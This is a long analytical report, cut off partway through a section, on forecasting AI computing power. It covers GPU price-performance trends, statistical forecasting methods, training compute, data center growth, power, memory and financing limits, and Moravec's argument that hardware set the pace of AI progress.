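Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia's GB300 delivers about 200 times the performance of the P100 of 2016 for about 5.5 times the price in constant dollars, or about 37 times the performance per dollar. The two chips came out 9.4 years apart, so performance per dollar rose at a rate of tenfold in just under six years. Extending the long-run rate over the same 9.4 years gives a gain of about 220-fold, which is six times too high, while extending the recent rate gives about 5-fold, which is seven times too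 low.

The 37-fold gain is measured in bit-operations, with the GB300 running at 4 bits and the P100 at 16. Nvidia lists the 4-bit speed of a rack of 72 GB300s as 1,080 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s without skipping zeros, or 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP/s per chip. The table's other speeds come from Epoch AI's hardware data, and the gains per dollar are calculated using Epoch AI's price ratio of 5.5.

| Measure | P100, FLOP/s | GB300, FLOP/s | Gain in speed | Gain per dollar |
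|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32-bit, ordinary cores | 9.3 × 10¹² | 8 × 10¹³ | 8.6× | 1.6× |
| 16-bit, fastest units | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 130× | 24× |
| Bit-operations, best precision | 16-bit speed × 16 | 4-bit speed × 4 | about 200× | 37× |
| Operations, any precision | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | 790× | about 140× |

Which forecast looks better depends on the row. If a 4-bit operation counts as much as a 16-bit one, the long-run rate's forecast is within a factor of two. At 16 bits, that forecast is nine times too high and the recent rate's is about five times too low. Matrix units account for a factor of roughly eight in the 16-bit row. Without them, value rose only about threefold in nine years, less than even the recent rate predicts.

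AI Impacts measured 32-bit peak speed, and on that measure the GB300 hardly improves on the P100. But this comparison is unfair, because AI Impacts tracked the best-value chips on the market, and data center GPUs rarely are. Epoch AI's set of 57 best-value GPUs is a closer match. Their 32-bit speed per dollar grew tenfold every 9.8 years between 2006 and 2021, near the fast end of AI Impacts' range. The 2017 estimate was therefore reasonable for 32-bit speed per dollar, but it was a poor guide to the price of training neural networks, because Nvidia was putting its new transistors into circuits that a 32-bit benchmark doesn't measure.

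### A projection from 2023

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely*, Allyn-Feuer and Sanders (2023) forecast artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do nearly all valuable work. They estimated the hardware trend by comparing Nvidia's eight-GPU servers, using launch prices in 2023 dollars. Speed per dollar rose 2.1-fold from the A100 server of 2020 to the H100 server of 2023, or about 27 percent a year. Fifteen more years at that pace would raise it about 38-fold.

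They expected progress to slow, but allowed for a 10-fold to 100-fold gain, or 17 to 36 percent a year. They broke down the gain from the A100 to the H100 into 50 percent more transistors in a given area, a 40 percent faster clock and 50 percent more operations per transistor per cycle. They thought the clock gain was very unlikely to recur. Transistors per dollar had fallen slightly between the A100 and H100 servers, after doubling in the previous generation.

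They also found that growth in speed per dollar slowed, from a 4.1-fold gain between the V100 and A100 servers to a 2.1-fold gain between the A100 and H100. Most of that slowdown is a measurement error. Their speed for the A100 server, 5.0 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, is twice what Epoch AI's figure gives for eight A100s, because it includes the speedup from skipping zeros, while their V100 speed does not. When all the speeds are measured the same way, speed per dollar roughly doubled in both generations.

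Epoch AI's rate for 2023 to 2025 is 49 percent a year, nearly double the projection's 27 percent. Over 15 years, that rate would produce an almost 400-fold gain, well beyond the projected range. But Epoch AI uses the prices of bare chips, weights the chips by spending and uses each chip's best precision. Comparing only the H100 in early 2023 with the GB300 in late 2025, at Epoch AI's prices, gives about 47 percent a year with 4-bit arithmetic and 27 percent with 16-bit. The projection has therefore been fairly accurate so far on a measure close to its own, and the slowdown has not yet appeared.

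Whole-server prices may show a different trend once enough of them are available for the newest chips. An older Epoch AI series used them, dividing the price of an eight-GPU server by eight, but it adjusted for inflation with a producer price index for the data industry instead of consumer prices. The wording of a rate can also mislead. *The Price of Progress* cites Rahman's 2024 estimate that the cost of a given level of hardware performance fell 30 percent a year. Taken literally, this means performance per dollar rose 43 percent a year, since 1 / 0.7 is 1.43.

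### Technology costs as a random walk

A fitted line treats every departure from the trend as temporary. If chips are unusually expensive this year, the line implies that next year's price will probably be back on trend. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, use a different model, a random walk with drift:

yₜ = yₜ₋₁ + μ + nₜ

Here y is the logarithm of a technology's cost, μ is the average yearly change (the drift) and n is a random shock with standard deviation K. Each shock changes the cost permanently, and later shocks add to it. The forecast starts from the latest cost, not from the trend line, and its rate depends only on the first and last points. For Epoch AI's 12 quarters, that rate is 40 percent a year instead of 49.

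Errors grow with the length of the forecast for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and any mistake in the estimated drift repeats every year. For a forecast τ years ahead, based on m past yearly changes, the expected squared error in units of K² is

(m − 1) / (m − 3) × (τ + τ² / m)

The τ comes from new shocks and the τ²/m from the error in the drift. The fraction in front accounts for the error in estimating K. It doubles the expected squared error when m is 5, and the formula works only when m is greater than 3. Epoch AI's series from 2023 to 2025 is therefore too short to use this method with yearly changes.

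Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from transistors and DRAM (computer memory) to beer and polystyrene. They repeatedly put themselves at a past date, estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and compared the forecast with what followed. This gave 6,391 forecasts of up to 20 years. Actual squared errors were about twice as large as the formula predicts, because a good year tends to follow a good year. They corrected for this with a parameter θ, the share of one year's shock that carries into the next, and found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors at nearly all horizons:

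A* = −2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²) × (τ + τ²/m)
standard deviation of the error = K × √(A* / (1 + θ²))

The test makes the model look slightly more accurate than it is. It includes only the 53 of 66 technologies whose costs fell significantly over the whole record, and a forecaster at the start of the record could not have known which ones those would be. Progress also tended to be slower than predicted in forecasts more than about 11 years ahead.

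Epoch AI's 470 GPUs can serve as an example. Their performance per dollar doubled every 2.46 years over 15 years, so the central forecast for the next ten is 2^(10/2.46), or 17-fold. No published K exists for this series, but Farmer and Lafond measured 0.24 for transistors, and their fitted relation between drift and volatility gives 0.23 for a technology improving at the GPUs' rate. With m = 15, τ = 10 and K = 0.24:

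τ + τ²/m = 10 + 100/15 = 16.7
A* = −1.26 + 2.573 × 16.7 = 41.6
standard deviation = 0.24 × √(41.6 / 1.397) = 1.31

Two standard deviations are 2.62, and e^2.62 is about 14. The 95 percent range therefore runs from 17 / 14 to 17 × 14, or from 1.2-fold to about 230-fold. The confidence interval for the slope, 2.24 to 2.72 years, gives a range of only 13-fold to 22-fold.

The lower end looks too pessimistic for a technology that attracts so much investment, and the volatility estimate comes from another source. Still, the gains per dollar from the P100 to the GB300 ranged from 1.6-fold to about 140-fold, depending on the measure. All of these gains fall within the wide range but outside the narrow one.

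Errors in the test also shrank as Farmer and Lafond used longer histories, up to 16 years, the longest period that enough of their data covered. This favors using longer records when the measure stays the same. It doesn't settle the choice AI Impacts faced in 2017, because its long and short records covered different kinds of hardware.

### Calendar time or production

Extending a trend by date assumes that hardware improves just because time passes. In 1936 Theodore Wright, who studied the cost of airplanes, proposed that costs depend on experience:

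cost = B × (cumulative production)^(−w)

For example, *From Sputnik to Starship*, a recent study of space launches, found that each 1 percent increase in the total payload sent to space went with a 0.34 percent fall in the launch cost per kilogram. With w = 0.34, each doubling of the total cuts the cost by 21 percent.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy, Farmer and colleagues, 2013) compared Wright's law with a steady exponential decline in cost, which it calls Moore's law, and with four other formulas. It applied the same kind of test at past dates to cost and production records for 62 technologies. Wright's law gave slightly better forecasts than the others, but differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between the laws. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) likewise found that when either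 Wright's law or Moore's law gave a large error, the other usually gave a similar one in the same direction.

Moore's law and Wright's law make similar forecasts because production of most technologies also grows exponentially. If cumulative production grows at rate h and cost falls at rate g, then cost is proportional to cumulative production raised to the power −w, where w = g / h, and the two laws make identical forecasts. Their forecasts diverge when the growth rate of production changes.

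For AI chips the difference could be large. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter grows 2.5× a year, while performance per dollar grows 1.49×. If cumulative sales grow at the same pace as quarterly ones, w = ln 1.49 / ln 2.5 = 0.44, so each doubling of cumulative sales cuts the cost by about 26 percent. Suppose quarterly sales then stay at their present level for ten years. Cumulative sales would grow about tenfold, and Wright's law predicts a 2.7-fold gain in performance per dollar, compared with 54-fold under the calendar trend.

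This value of w is questionable because faster chips raise both performance per dollar and the amount of computing power sold, so the two would move together even if nobody learned anything from production. The timing also doesn't fit learning from production. Sales of computing power grew about sixfold in 2023, when performance per dollar was nearly flat, then grew more slowly while performance per dollar roughly doubled each year. Nagy and colleagues' data on other technologies also include few cases in which production fell significantly, and those cases matter most here. Even so, a forecast that assumes a sharp drop in chip spending should probably use a rate below the calendar trend, since less spending also means less research.

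### Faster than exponential

Moravec thought a straight line was too pessimistic. On a logarithmic chart of computing per dollar since 1900, he saw a curve bending upward. By his account, performance rose a thousandfold between 1900 and 1940 and a millionfold between 1940 and 1980, and the pace increased again after 1980. In 1999 the computer scientist Jim Gray likewise wrote in *What Next?* that progress "seems to be accelerating".

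The data available at the time supported an accelerating trend. Nordhaus found that growth rates rose after 1980, and Sandberg and Bostrom found that a tenfold gain in MIPS per dollar had most recently taken 3.5 years, compared with 5.6 years over the whole period. Farmer and Lafond accept that very long records suggest acceleration, and that a constant rate may be a reasonable approximation only over periods of 50 years or less.

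However, extending a curve is much harder than extending a line. In Moravec's history, computing grew a thousandfold (10^3) in one 40-year period and a millionfold (10^6) in the next. The following gain would be a billionfold (10^9) if the exponent rises by three each period, or a trillionfold (10^12) if it doubles. Both patterns fit the history equally well, but their forecasts differ by a factor of a thousand by 2020.

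The early machines also account for much of the bend. AI Impacts describes growth before the 1940s as small and ambiguous. For that period, Muehlhauser and Rieber's data show a tenfold gain about every 20 years, while Nordhaus found that performance per dollar fell. The switch from mechanical calculators to electronic computers could produce an upward bend even if growth did not steadily accelerate within either technology. The slower growth in GPU price-performance after 2006 is also evidence against steady acceleration. Even the 49 percent annual growth since 2023 is well below the 80 percent Nordhaus measured for the last two decades of the twentieth century.

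### Signs of a bad fit

The easiest sign that a single growth rate fits the data poorly is a long run of points on the same side of the fitted line. In Epoch AI's 12 quarters, the first two points lie above the line, the next six below it and the last four above it again. Independent scatter rarely produces such runs. The fitted rate of 49 percent a year averages a flat period and a steep one, and describes neither. Extended for ten years, the flat period's 6 percent a year gives a 1.8-fold gain, the average rate gives 54-fold and the steep period's yearly doubling gives about 1,000-fold.

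A slope is also suspect if it changes a lot when the analyst adds or removes a few points, or if it depends on which products the analyst includes. Epoch AI checked its GPU data for this kind of bias because it had left out chips without a known price. It fitted the trend in speed to 1,848 GPUs, including those without prices, and got nearly the same slope as for the 470 with prices.

A very close fit can also be a bad sign. Nagy and colleagues tested a formula by Nordhaus that combines calendar time with cumulative production. It matched past costs well, but its extra parameter had fitted noise. They dropped it from their comparison because its errors on later costs were large and inconsistent. Holding back the last few years of data and forecasting them is a better test than R², the share of past variation that a formula explains.

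Short records can also make growth appear to level off when it hasn't. *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* (2020) notes that a short stretch of noisy exponential data can look like an S-curve (a slow start, a fast middle and a plateau), which disappears in longer data. It cites the optical equipment used to print chips, whose performance appeared to level off, but the plateau did not last. A forecaster who expects a plateau therefore needs a reason from physics or economics in addition to a few data points below the trend.

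Some bad fits come from errors in the data. Epoch AI found 20 GPUs whose listed 16-bit speed was about 60 times lower than their 32-bit speed, while every other chip was at least as fast at 16 bits. It removed those figures as probable errors. A factor of 60 is almost six doublings, so a few such points near one end of a short series can change its slope more than several years of real progress would.

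## Estimating how much computing AI will have

Price-performance trends show how much computing a dollar will buy. A forecaster also needs to know how many dollars developers will spend, or how many chips they will have and how long they will run them. For example, a run on 100,000 H100s for 90 days at 40 percent utilization, using their 16-bit peak speed, comes to

100,000 × 9.9 × 10¹⁴ × 0.40 × 7.78 × 10⁶ = 3.1 × 10²⁶ FLOP

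The largest known training run produced Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the run used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and still listed it as the largest in September 2026. On the same assumptions, it would have taken 162,000 H100s 90 days. According to *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, xAI's Colossus data center in Memphis had 200,000 chips by March 2025. That many chips could have completed the run in 73 days, so the estimate is at least physically plausible.

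Companies may have done larger training runs that they haven't disclosed. Epoch AI has searched for undisclosed runs above 10²⁵ FLOP by looking for models that score at least as well on tests as the weakest models known to have used that much compute. This is a sensible way to find candidates, but a model whose training compute was inferred from its test scores cannot be used as evidence that compute predicts ability.

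### Training compute since 2012

In 2018 OpenAI reported that the computing used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, or grown 11.5× a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* cites a later measurement of 4.2× a year for 2018 to 2024. Over those six years, the lower rate multiplies training compute by about 5,500, while OpenAI's rate would have multiplied it by 2.4 million. Even if chips had improved as fast as they have since 2023, spending would have had to grow nearly eightfold every year to sustain OpenAI's rate.

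Sevilla and co-authors (2022) divided the history of training compute into three eras. Until about 2010, training compute doubled roughly every 20 months, close to the pace of Moore's law. It then began to double about every six months as researchers took up deep learning, which uses neural networks with many layers. From late 2015, companies also trained a separate class of very large models, which used 10 to 100 times as much compute as other models of their time. The compute used for these large models doubled about every 10 months. OpenAI's data spanned the start of this third era, so OpenAI probably fitted a one-time jump to bigger budgets as part of a steady trend.

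Epoch AI currently estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown 5× a year since 2020, with a 90 percent range of 4× to 6×. Over four years, that range implies growth of between 256-fold and about 1,300-fold.

Evidence on training compute from the past 18 months is thin. Growth of 5× a year from Grok 4 implies a training run of about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP by December 2026. The largest known data center, SpaceX's Colossus 2, has the capacity of 1.5 million H100s by Epoch AI's estimate, and would need a little over 90 days to complete such a run if it did nothing else. Nobody has announced a run of that size. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) acknowledges that data on closed models, whose developers keep the details private, have been limited since early 2025. Training compute may have stayed on trend without public disclosure or fallen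 below it, so forecasters should treat 5× a year as a measurement that ends in 2025.

The first model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP was Grok-3, in February 2025. Epoch AI has projected about 30 such models by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. These projections are based on past trends continuing, so they would be too high if growth in training compute has slowed.

### How much of the growth came from spending

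*Trends in AI Supercomputers* defines an AI supercomputer as a machine on one campus that can train large models. It fitted trends to 57 machines that ranked among the world's ten fastest at 16 bits when they started work, between 2019 and early 2025:

| Quantity | Growth per year | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| Speed at 16 bits | 2.5× | 2.4–2.7× |
| Number of chips | 1.6× | 1.5–1.8× |
| Speed per chip | 1.6× | 1.5–1.7× |
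| Hardware cost, adjusted for inflation | 1.9× | 1.8–2.1× |
| Power | 2.0× | 1.6–2.2× |
| Speed per watt | 1.34× | 1.25–1.43× |

Speed grew 2.5× a year and cost grew 1.9×, so speed per dollar grew about 1.3× a year. Higher spending accounted for 70 percent of the growth in speed, measured on a logarithmic scale. The cost of each machine is an estimate that, according to the study, has a 90 percent chance of being within a factor of three of the true cost.

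With a fixed budget, the fastest machine would double in speed every two and a half years instead of every nine months. Over five years it would become about four times as fast, compared with 98 times on the full trend.

Spending growth could hit a limit much sooner than chip improvement. The hardware for Colossus cost about $7 billion. If the cost of such a machine grows 1.9× a year, it will reach roughly $200 billion in 2030 and $33 trillion in 2038, about as much as the US economy now produces in a year. Improving 1.3× a year would not bring chips to their physical limits in that period. A forecast that extends the 2.5× rate into the late 2030s therefore assumes that AI will have made the economy far larger.

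Longer training runs are another source of growth that will run out. The largest companies' machines became 3.0× faster each year, measuring each at its best precision, and runs became 1.4× longer, which together allow training compute to grow 4.2× a year. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* calculates that the largest runs would last 16 months by 2030 if they kept lengthening at that rate. A developer would probably do better to start later with newer chips and methods. If runs stop getting longer, the machines will have to grow faster to keep training compute on its trend.

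### The supply of chips in late 2026

According to Epoch AI, chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, three times as many as a year earlier. Fewer were running, because data centers take time to install chips. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million were in operation, and if it takes two quarters, about 12 million were. When the total sold triples in a year, counting all of it as running can overstate working capacity by two thirds.

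Epoch AI previously estimated that the total capacity of AI chips had grown 3.3× a year since 2022, doubling every seven months. The nine-month doubling time given above is a newer estimate, from October 2026, and measures growth in new sales since 2024. Although the two estimates measure different things, most of the difference between them probably comes from the 2023 surge in sales, which only the older one includes. Over three years, the older rate gives 36-fold growth and the newer one 16-fold.

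Epoch AI also sees some signs of a further slowdown since 2024. These signs are not statistically significant, and buyers may have been waiting for Nvidia's next generation, Rubin, which had contributed nothing to Nvidia's reported sales by the quarter that ended in July. But Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped twice as much computing power in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. Its third-quarter shipments came to 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of all the computing power the industry had sold by the end of 2025.

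Demand for computing has grown faster than supply. GPU rental prices rose about 30 percent in the early months of 2026, so developers who rent their chips got less computing for each dollar even as new chips offered more. Tech Brew's *The great compute crunch* (2026) reports that the shortage led Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to put stricter limits on its users and caused frequent outages that drove some business customers to competitors.

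### Who owns the chips and who uses them

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together own 71 percent of AI computing power, up from 63 percent in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the world total. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the computing power they use.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much five leading developers were using in December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

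| Developer | Central estimate | 90 percent range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The central estimates add up to 6.1 million, or 38 percent of the 16 million in operation. Much of the rest runs other companies' models, cloud services and the recommendation systems that choose posts and advertisements.

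OpenAI's figure comes from its power capacity, which the company disclosed was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) divides such figures by the power each chip needs, including its share of the server and other equipment. An H100 needs about 1,450 watts. A GB200 needs about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.53 H100s. OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts could therefore run 1.3 million H100s, or enough GB200s to match 2.3 million H100s. Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI rents the same mix of chips that Nvidia was selling shortly before, which gives the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s.

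Spending provides a separate check on the estimate from power. OpenAI reportedly paid $16.3 billion for cloud computing in 2025, which implies 1.64 million H100-equivalents at the end of the year, based on rental prices at the time. The two methods agree less well for the end of 2024, with 384,000 from power and 506,000 from spending. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI's computing grew 17-fold between 2023 and 2025, but that growth starts from only 103,000 H100-equivalents, and errors in such a small base can change the growth rate considerably.

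A developer cannot put all its chips into one training run. In 2025, OpenAI used about half its computing to serve users and about half for research and development, which includes training. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than the final runs that produced its models. Anthropic spent most of its 2025 computing budget on research and training. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says it would have been "pretty irresponsible" for OpenAI, when it had roughly 500,000 chips, to tie up about half of them in one run for three months, because it also needed them for users and experiments.

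Suppose OpenAI had put a fifth of its December 2025 capacity, or about 350,000 H100-equivalents, into one training run. In 90 days at 40 percent utilization, the run would have used 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, about twice Grok 4's total. Assuming that the run used all of OpenAI's capacity would make the estimate five times as large. The share that goes to a single run is one of the least certain inputs in such a forecast, and developers rarely disclose it.

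Leading developers' computing power has been growing faster than the industry's total because they have been taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025. Epoch AI considers a scenario in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20 percent of the world total and quadruple their computing power every year while the total triples. Together they would have about 40 percent after two and a half years and 80 percent after five. From then on they could grow only as fast as the industry. For them to keep quadrupling, the industry would have to more than double its spending every year, from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

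So far that limit has not slowed either company much. Anthropic's spending on computing is growing 4× a year and OpenAI's 3×, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

### The largest data centers

Individual data centers have grown even faster than chip sales. Epoch AI found in June 2026 that the record for computing capacity at one site had doubled every seven months since August 2024. The table adds Colossus 2's latest size to some of the record holders on that list:

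| Date | Site | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 | 100,000 |
| February 2025 | Colossus 1 | 200,000 |
| June 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 300,000 |
| December 2025 | Amazon New Carlisle | 470,000 |
| May 2026 | Meta Prometheus | 760,000 |
| November 2026 | Colossus 2 | 1,500,000 |
| January 2028 (planned) | Meta Hyperion | 3,700,000 |

The record doubled every 6.7 months from Colossus 1 to Colossus 2. Going from Colossus 2 to Hyperion would take 14 months and multiply the record by 2.5, a doubling every 11 months. At the earlier rate, the record would reach 6 million by then. The known plans therefore imply a slowdown, but Epoch AI's database covers only about 44 percent of the world's AI computing, so a site outside it could take the record.

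Plans for individual sites also change quickly. *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs each month* (Lee, 2025) projected that Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin would be able to do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month by the end of 2027. Six months later, the last stage that Epoch AI listed for the site was 890,000 H100-equivalents in February 2027, enough for perhaps 50 runs a month. Colossus 2, by contrast, is now well above the 1.1 million H100-equivalents that the list gave for July 2026.

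All these record holders are in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, Huawei's data center at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has a capacity of about 105,000 H100-equivalents, or 7 percent of Colossus 2's. Colossus 1 passed that size in early 2025.

A gigawatt-scale data center takes about 2.1 years to build, so companies must already be working on most of the sites that will open before the end of 2028. Satellite images and permits can reveal these sites, and counting them is probably a better way to estimate AI computing capacity over the next two years than extending a fitted trend. Beyond that, few projects are far enough along to count.

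### Electricity and local opposition

The record for electrical power at one site has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024. The record for computing has grown faster, at 3.3× a year, because newer chips do more computing per watt. The two rates imply that computing per watt improved about 1.4× a year. If a site's power supply stopped growing, replacing its chips could still increase its computing, but only at roughly that rate.

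Epoch AI calculated in *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer* that about 15 million H100-equivalents would draw over 10 gigawatts, twice New York City's average use, not counting cooling or the rest of the servers. By July 2026, AI was drawing tens of gigawatts worldwide. The consulting firm McKinsey projects that data center demand could reach 156 gigawatts by 2030, according to The Information.

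Power is scarce well before then. Tech Brew quotes the head of one cloud company as saying that the power available through 2026 was "already all spoken for". That is one executive's view, and the company benefits when customers sign early. But the claim fits Anthropic's recent expansion, in which Anthropic is drawing on five separate data center projects, with different developers and power connections, instead of waiting for one large site.

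*Trends in AI Supercomputers* lists opposition from local communities among the likely obstacles to a very large site, along with permits and shortages of electrical equipment. Opposition affects a forecast mostly by delaying sites. If the record for computing power at a single site doubles every seven months, a site that would have matched the record will have less than a third of it when it opens a year late. The delay reduces total computing less if the owner can send the chips elsewhere. Refusals in many places at once would reduce it much more, because a company would then have nowhere to put the chips.

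Developers can also train one model across several sites, as Google DeepMind reportedly did for Gemini 1.0 and OpenAI for GPT-4.5. The power available at the largest site therefore does not strictly limit the largest training run, but sending data between sites makes such runs harder to organize.

### Chips and memory

An AI chip needs a logic die (the piece of silicon that does the arithmetic), high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging to join the two. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* finds that all three have been in tight supply since 2023.

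Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon used over 90 percent of the world's advanced packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12 percent of the most advanced logic production. Factories that make logic for phones and other computers could switch to AI chips if AI companies paid more. This would give AI at most eight times as much logic without any new factories. If the number of AI chips grew 1.6× a year and each used the same amount of logic, they would need the entire 2025 supply in about four and a half years. They would reach that point sooner if companies kept putting more silicon into each chip.

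Memory and packaging have no such reserve, so their suppliers have to build more capacity. Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*. Memory's share of spending on AI chip components rose from 52 to 63 percent between early 2024 and late 2025, while packaging's share fell from 19 to 15 percent.

A memory shortage would limit the number of AI agents in use more directly than it would limit training. Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that the memory shipped through 2027 could support between 33 million and 171 million agents at once on leading models, or billions on efficient open ones. The range is wide largely because the memory each agent needs varies with the model as well as the hardware.

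Estimates of future chip production also vary widely. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* starts from 2 to 4.5 million chips a year and applies annual growth of 1.3× to 2×, which gives 7.4 million to 144 million chips in 2030. A machine with 2 million chips would take 27 percent of that year's production at the low end and 1 percent at the high end.

### Cash flow and debt

The five big cloud companies have paid for most of the expansion out of their own earnings. Their capital spending has grown about 70 percent a year, and their operating cash flow about 23 percent. In June 2026 Epoch AI projected that capital spending would overtake operating cash flow in the third quarter. If both rates continued for three years after that, spending would be 2.6 times cash flow, and the companies would have to raise more than 60 percent of the money elsewhere.

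Some of them were already close to the limit. The Next Web (2026) reports that Amazon's free cash flow, the money left after capital spending, fell to $1.2 billion in the year to March 2026, from about $26 billion a year earlier. The investment firm Orion notes that Alphabet, Google's parent, had its first quarter of negative free cash flow as a public company, while Microsoft's free cash flow stayed positive. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout from cash flow alone*. All five companies remained profitable, so those with negative free cash flow can keep expanding, but only with investors' money.

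Expectations for spending in 2026 rose anyway, from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) points out that some of this money goes to data center leases, power contracts and the upkeep of existing systems rather than chips. A forecaster who divides total capital spending by the price of a chip will therefore overestimate the number of chips.

Lenders have so far been willing to help finance AI computing. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind an expansion that Anthropic announced when its annualized revenue was under $9 billion. About $34.5 billion of it pays for more than a gigawatt of Google's TPUs, and $15.2 billion pays for data centers with room for 1.43 gigawatts of equipment. Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The Information,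 introducing a panel of cloud and finance executives, instead calls capital the primary bottleneck.

The terms of the TPU loans are a reason for some caution about Epoch AI's conclusion. Broadcom, which profits from selling the chips, agreed to cover most of the losses on $30 billion of the debt if Anthropic stops paying. Most of that debt pays 5.75 percent interest. Lenders put only $4.5 billion into the part without Broadcom's support and charged 8.5 percent. They relied heavily on Broadcom's credit, and a supplier can guarantee only so many of its own sales. Broadcom and its partners want to finance over 20 gigawatts of such projects through 2028, which would cost about $760 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion in up-front costs per gigawatt.

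In the first quarter of 2026, investment in data centers and computing equipment was 1.4 percent of US gross domestic product, twice its share before the AI boom. It could double again without reaching any obvious ceiling. At 70 percent growth a year, though, it would double in 16 months and grow 14-fold in five years, so money seems likely to become a tighter limit than electricity or memory before the mid-2030s.

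### The projection for 2030

*Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if past trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips, a hardware cost of $200 billion, a 16-bit peak of 2 × 10²² FLOP/s and a power draw of 9 gigawatts. That peak equals that of 20 million H100s, as many as the whole industry had sold by the end of 2025. According to the paper, the chips and the money are feasible, but a single site probably could not get 9 gigawatts, about the output of nine nuclear reactors.

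Its projection for June 2026 can now be checked against Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Epoch AI listed as the largest in mid-2026:

| | Projected, June 2026 | New Carlisle, mid-2026 | Projected, June 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100-equivalents | 500,000 | about 700,000 | 20 million |
| Power | 600 megawatts | 1.1 gigawatts | 9 gigawatts |
| Cost | $14 billion | $35 billion | $200 billion |
| Chips | 300,000 | 700,000 (end of 2025) | 2 million |

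New Carlisle is ahead of the projection in every row, but the comparisons of cost and chip count exaggerate its lead. The projected costs cover hardware alone, while $35 billion is the site's total capital cost. Adding the study's allowance of $10 billion per gigawatt for buildings raises the 2026 projection to $20 billion. The site uses Amazon's Trainium2 chips, each of which has about two thirds of an H100's computing power. The difference between 16-bit and 8-bit H100-equivalents hardly matters here, because most recent chips are about twice as fast at 8 bits as at 16.

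Colossus 2 has since pulled further ahead of the projection, which did not reach 1.5 million H100-equivalents until about autumn 2027. Growing from that size to 20 million by June 2030 would now require doubling every 11.5 months, and the plans for Hyperion imply doubling every 11 months until early 2028. Power needs to double only every 16 months from New Carlisle's level. As of late 2026, the projection looks achievable and perhaps slightly low, though no company has yet built a site even a quarter of the projected size. Epoch AI also concluded, in a study commissioned by Google DeepMind, that the bottlenecks up to 2030 can probably be overcome, according to its *Epoch Impact Report 2025*.

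Even if someone builds the machine on time, it will be too small to keep training compute on trend. In 90 days at 40 percent utilization, it could do 6 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If training compute grows 5× a year from Grok 4, a run in June 2030 would take 1.3 × 10³⁰ FLOP, about 20 times as much. A 16-month run would reduce the shortfall to a factor of four, and 8-bit arithmetic could halve that, but the developer would still need two such machines working together. Growth in training compute will probably fall below 5× a year before 2030, even if data centers keep growing as projected.

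## Testing whether faster computers caused earlier advances in AI

Projections of training compute can forecast AI progress only if more computing leads to better AI. The evidence for this is mostly historical and bears on three claims. The first is that faster hardware was necessary, meaning that past advances could not have happened on older machines. The second is that it was sufficient, meaning that the advances would have followed once researchers had the machines, whatever else they lacked. The third is that it set the pace, meaning that AI improved faster when researchers' computers improved faster. Hardware-based forecasts need the third claim, but much of the evidence cited for it supports only the first.

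### Moravec's stalled decades

Moravec made the best-known case that hardware set the pace, in the same 1998 paper that compiled the prices of about 150 machines. The argument has four premises:

1. Computers became about a hundred thousand times more powerful between 1960 and 1990.
2. Individual AI programs ran at about 1 MIPS throughout those years.
3. AI made little progress in the same period.
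4. After 1990 the power available to each program doubled every year, reaching 500 MIPS by 1998, and progress resumed.

AI programs stayed at 1 MIPS because the money spent on each computer fell about as fast as the price of computing. In *Power and Presence*, Moravec (1998) describes researchers using $10 million supercomputers in the mid-1960s, $1 million machines in the 1970s, $100,000 minicomputers in the early 1980s and $10,000 workstations a few years later. Defense funding had shrunk, and more research groups were sharing what remained.

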